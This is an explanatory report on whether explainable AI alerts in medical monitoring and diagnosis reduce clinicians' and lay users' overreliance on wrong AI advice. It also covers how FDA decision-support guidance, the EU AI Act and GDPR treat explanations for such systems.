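Many monitoring devices send alerts straight to the wearer, who may know little about medicine. Xu, Hu and colleagues studied both lay people and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the 12. Participants saw its prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, a set of similar images or a written account from a language model. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

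| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations gave the best overall result but also did the most damage when the AI was wrong. By these figures, they would be better than no explanation only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The language model rarely described features that weren't there, but it often made ordinary ones sound like signs of cancer, and people without medical training had little basis for disputing this.

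In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. On their own, they put the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by about 21.5 percentage points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors coped well with the AI's errors and did best when they saw its prediction without an explanation. Their medical knowledge, rather than the explanations, protected them from the errors.

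That protection has limits. Both doctors and lay people did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Doctors also deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Doctors trained in AI can be misled too. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions.

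Comparing cases that a tool gets right with cases it gets wrong can exaggerate overreliance. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were 62.5% accurate when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it did not. Part of that gap may be because the children the tool misdiagnosed were also harder for people to diagnose. The dermatology figures are more convincing because they compare people's accuracy with and without AI help.

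### Studies in which explanations helped

Some randomised evidence suggests that explanations improve accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

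The 7.2-point difference in accuracy can't all be credited to the explanation, because the advice was different too. The language model diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, and 15 when asked only for a diagnosis. That one extra case could account for up to five points if it changed every radiologist's answer. The interval for the 7.2 points starts at 0.3, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The overall accuracy figures therefore don't establish Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, though it may be true.

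Specialists have also gained a little from other kinds of explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations in the style of a dermatologist's reasoning. With the explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, then to 88.5% with heat maps as well, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only 16% of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

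### Mixed results, and almost none from monitoring

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Thirteen of these studies measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

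The effect on trust was just as inconsistent. Explanations improved clinicians' attitudes in four studies, worsened them in three and made no difference in three. In two of the studies where trust fell, the explanations accompanied incorrect advice, so clinicians were right to become more suspicious.

These counts are weak evidence about monitoring because 36 of the 45 studies concerned diagnosis and only two took place in real clinical settings. Jackson and colleagues also excluded explicitly programmed systems, which rules out expert-written scores such as NEWS. Reviews of particular technologies have the same gap. None of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or changed their decisions because of them.

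Whether nurses and doctors catch more errors with a readable alert than with an equally accurate opaque one is largely untested. The nearest evidence suggests that any benefit is small on average and unreliable when the model is wrong. A hospital should not count readability as a safety measure until someone has tested it at the bedside.

### Why developers find errors that users miss

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that the pricing formula gave bathrooms a very large weight, so they knew it would overprice an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. When they tested participants on that apartment, those who could also see the weight were less likely to correct the price than those who could not.

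The researchers were looking for a mistake, had the whole model in front of them and could take as long as they liked, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. A clinician judging an alert is in much the same position as the participants, but with less time. Caruana and colleagues could ask why asthma would ever lower the risk of death. An emergency doctor who sees asthma slightly lower one patient's score might assume there was a good reason for it and move on to the next patient.

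Time pressure probably makes this worse. An editorial on the *JAMA* study, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, warned that time pressure was likely to compound the errors caused by overreliance on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, also links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

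Bedside staff are better placed than developers to notice a wrong measurement. If a nurse sees that three points of a patient's NEWS total come from an oxygen saturation of 88%, the nurse can check whether the sensor has slipped off the finger. A developer could not find that fault by studying the model beforehand. The experiments above did not focus on faulty measurements, so they may underestimate how useful a readable score is on a ward.

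Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement first, warning them about unusual cases and hiding the model's workings until they ask for them. Asking for a judgement first is awkward in monitoring, because nurses often come to the patient in response to the alert. A hospital could still have the nurse assess the patient before seeing the reasons for the alert. COMPOSER, the sepsis network, already does something similar to warning about unusual cases by withholding predictions for unfamiliar patients.

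*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging such designs by people's performance and recovery from errors as well as their confidence and trust. A hospital could do this cheaply before it adopts a warning score. It could show nurses past cases that include some false alerts, give only half the nurses the reasons for each alert, and count how many false alerts and how many real ones each group rejected.

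## What US and European law requires by way of explanation

There is little evidence so far that readable alerts are safer at the bedside, and US and European law give manufacturers little reason to build them. US law exempts some software from regulatory checks when a professional can review its recommendations, but most monitoring systems can't qualify, however simple their rules are. European law imposes more duties on medical AI, but none of them requires a readable model.

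### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a medical device, and its maker often needs permission from the FDA to sell it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law's four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

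1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals or patterns from sensor systems.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not primarily rely on the software.

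The FDA's advice on meeting the fourth condition is mostly about documentation, although the condition seems to favour readable models. Developers should state who the software is for and what inputs it needs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and tell the user when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. This advice applies however complex the software is, and the FDA mentions machine learning as one possible method, so a deep network could in principle meet the condition.

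One of the FDA's examples comes closer to requiring an explanation. In it, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program fails the fourth condition because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, describe the development and validation data, or show which variables most influenced each recommendation. A point score shows the influential variables automatically, while a network would need a post hoc method to identify them. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the harder it is for professionals to see how the software works, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device.

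### Why most monitoring systems don't qualify

Software that analyses sensor signals fails the first condition even if its whole procedure is one readable threshold. For example, the FDA counts a program as a device if it checks five consecutive gaps between heartbeats for irregularity and recommends further tests, although anyone could understand that rule.

A professional's written finding that an ECG shows atrial fibrillation, by contrast, counts as medical information. By the same reasoning, a calculator for the 2HELPS2B seizure score could meet the first condition if a specialist read the EEG and typed in the findings, but not if the software read the EEG itself. The first condition therefore favours systems in which a person extracts the features, whether or not the model using them is readable.

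The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as how to respond to an urgent alert, fails the fourth condition because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The law's four conditions do not themselves mention urgency. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it says increases under time pressure. The experiments in the previous section support this caution, but they also cast doubt on the assumption behind the exemption, that people who can review a model will catch its mistakes.

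The guidance is not binding, and a company could argue that the law permits more than the FDA thinks. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version, including a senior senator, accused the agency of adding conditions without a clear basis in the law.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on wellness products on 6 January 2026, then reissued the decision support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency did not ask for public comment beforehand. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

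The main change to the decision-support guidance concerns software that gives a single answer, such as one diagnosis or one risk. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One example is a program that predicts heart disease and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, so the change helps long-term risk scores much more than monitoring.

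The other changes do little for urgent alerts. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that the FDA dropped urgency from its reading of the third condition but kept it under the fourth. Under the revised guidance, isolated measurements, such as routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters, generally do not form a "pattern". Gonzalez and Newberger consider this more a clarification than a real change.

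Wearables benefited more from the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), under which the agency may now treat a non-invasive device that estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose as a wellness product. In practice, this exempts the product from medical device requirements. To qualify, the maker must intend the readings only for wellness and must have validated any values that resemble clinical ones.

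Such a product may tell the wearer that seeing a health professional could help, but the message must not name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal or give a clinical threshold. This gives manufacturers a reason to explain less, because the details that would help a wearer understand an alert can make the product a regulated device.

### Ward scores and a watch alert under the US rules

| Example | Can users read the model? | Main obstacle to the exemption | Likely status |
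|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2, added up on paper | Yes | None, because no software is involved | Outside the software rules |
| NEWS2, calculated by software that sends urgent alerts | Yes | Urgency, and sometimes repeated measurements | Device |
| Epic Deterioration Index with urgent alerts | No | Urgency and repeated measurements | Device |
| Apple's irregular-pulse alert | Only in part | Sensor signals, and a message to the wearer | Device |

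NEWS2, a ward score that nurses can work out by hand, is just as easy to understand when software calculates it. But the FDA lists software as a device if it uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration and alert staff. The Royal College of Physicians also recommends hourly measurement once a patient's NEWS2 total reaches 5. Less frequent readings might not count as a pattern, but software that used them to issue urgent alerts would still fail the fourth condition. Software that only adds up the points and displays the total is more likely to avoid regulation, because a separate FDA policy is lenient towards simple calculators for standard clinical scores.

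The Epic index would be a device for much the same reasons, so replacing it with automated NEWS2 alerts would probably not change a hospital's legal position. Apple also could not obtain the exemption by publishing its secret test for an irregular pulse, because the watch would still analyse a sensor signal and show its result to the wearer instead of a professional.

Apple's high blood pressure alert cannot count as a wellness feature either, because it names a disease. But a medical device can still be a black box. The alert reached the market with a validation study and a warning about missed cases, and it does not explain individual results to wearers.

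### When European law treats monitoring as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act applies to software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Automated NEWS2 therefore probably falls outside the Act, although medical device law may still apply. It is less clear whether the Act covers a learned point score, because an algorithm chose the points but the finished software only adds them up. Not all expert systems are exempt, since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives them their own category for the organisations that assess high-risk products.

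A monitoring system is usually high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. Most software that monitors vital functions or informs diagnosis or treatment meets these conditions. A learned sepsis alert and Apple's high blood pressure alert would normally qualify. A fitness tracker with no medical purpose would not qualify on this basis.

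Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients. Software that decides which patients an emergency department sees first could therefore be high-risk on both grounds. Annex III also lists emotion recognition, which might cover some stress-detecting wristbands.

### Transparency, oversight and the right to an explanation

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its "deployers", such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must cover the system's purpose, capabilities, limitations and accuracy. They must also describe any technical features that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable", which implies that not every system needs such features. The AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of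 Information* treats explanation techniques as one way to help meet these duties.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output and override it, and must stay aware of automation bias. A readable score makes some of this easier. A hospital using a neural network could also meet much of the requirement by training staff, obtaining reliable test results and setting a clear procedure for rejecting alerts. Neither article bans black-box models, but a supplier that kept a model's accuracy and limitations secret would break the rules.

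Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it covers few monitoring systems. It applies when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The right does not cover a ward monitor that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, though it might cover emergency triage software.

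People who wear a watch for private purposes get even less from these articles. The Act does not treat them as deployers, so Article 13 does not require the maker to help them interpret an alert. They also usually have no deployer from whom to demand an explanation under Article 86.

### Data protection and the 2025 ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also provides for explanations. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with tighter limits when they use health data. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. AlgoSoc concludes that the AI Act's right to an explanation matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

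Most ward alerts probably fall outside these rules because a nurse or doctor decides what to do, provided that person actually makes the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A hospital whose staff always followed a score could face the same argument. It is less clear whether the rules cover a patient who comes to harm because software raised no alert and nobody checked.

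In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, including which personal data went into the result and how. A complex formula or a description of every computational step would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much to disclose.

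The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is easy with a point score. Wearer B in the first section triggered an alert with 3 points, 2 of them for a breathing rate of 23. At 20 breaths a minute, the total would have been 1 and there would have been no alert.

A network that reads thousands of raw measurements would need another method to produce an equally clear answer. Such a method could meet the Court's standard, so the ruling does not ban black boxes. But the explanation must describe the procedure actually used, so a plausible post hoc explanation that does not match the network's behaviour would fall short.

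### The dates after the 2026 amendments

As of December 2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply. An amending regulation that postponed them took effect on 27 July, days before the first were due to start. Its stated reasons for postponing them are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR rules on automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
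| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments left the date of Article 86 unchanged, but its practical effect is doubtful for now because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Systems on the market before the high-risk duties start will also remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

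The EU may reduce the AI Act's duties for medical devices before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and could then limit duties such as those in Articles 13 and 14. It has also proposed changing how the AI Act applies to medical devices as part of a wider revision of device law (European Commission, 2025). Current device law requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence and manage risks, but not to use a readable model.

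### What manufacturers gain from readable rules

US and European law both mainly emphasize documentation, validation and human oversight. A readable model makes some of that work easier, especially explaining an individual result, but readability does not replace evidence that the model works. A manufacturer that replaced a well-tested neural network with an untested point score would still have to validate the score wherever device rules apply.

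In Europe, rules have the clearest legal advantage when they are written entirely by experts, because they may then fall outside the AI Act. Even when the Act covers a high-risk system, its data-quality requirements apply only to the test data if the developers did not train a model. A learned score such as 2HELPS2B is as readable as NEWS2, but if the Act covered it, its developers would also have to meet those requirements for the training data. Expert-written rules need no training data, which reduces both the paperwork and the need for labels.

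Documentation can also reveal faults that reading a model's formula would not. For exempt software, the FDA recommends disclosing inputs, data and validation results, the areas where Epic's first sepsis model had problems.
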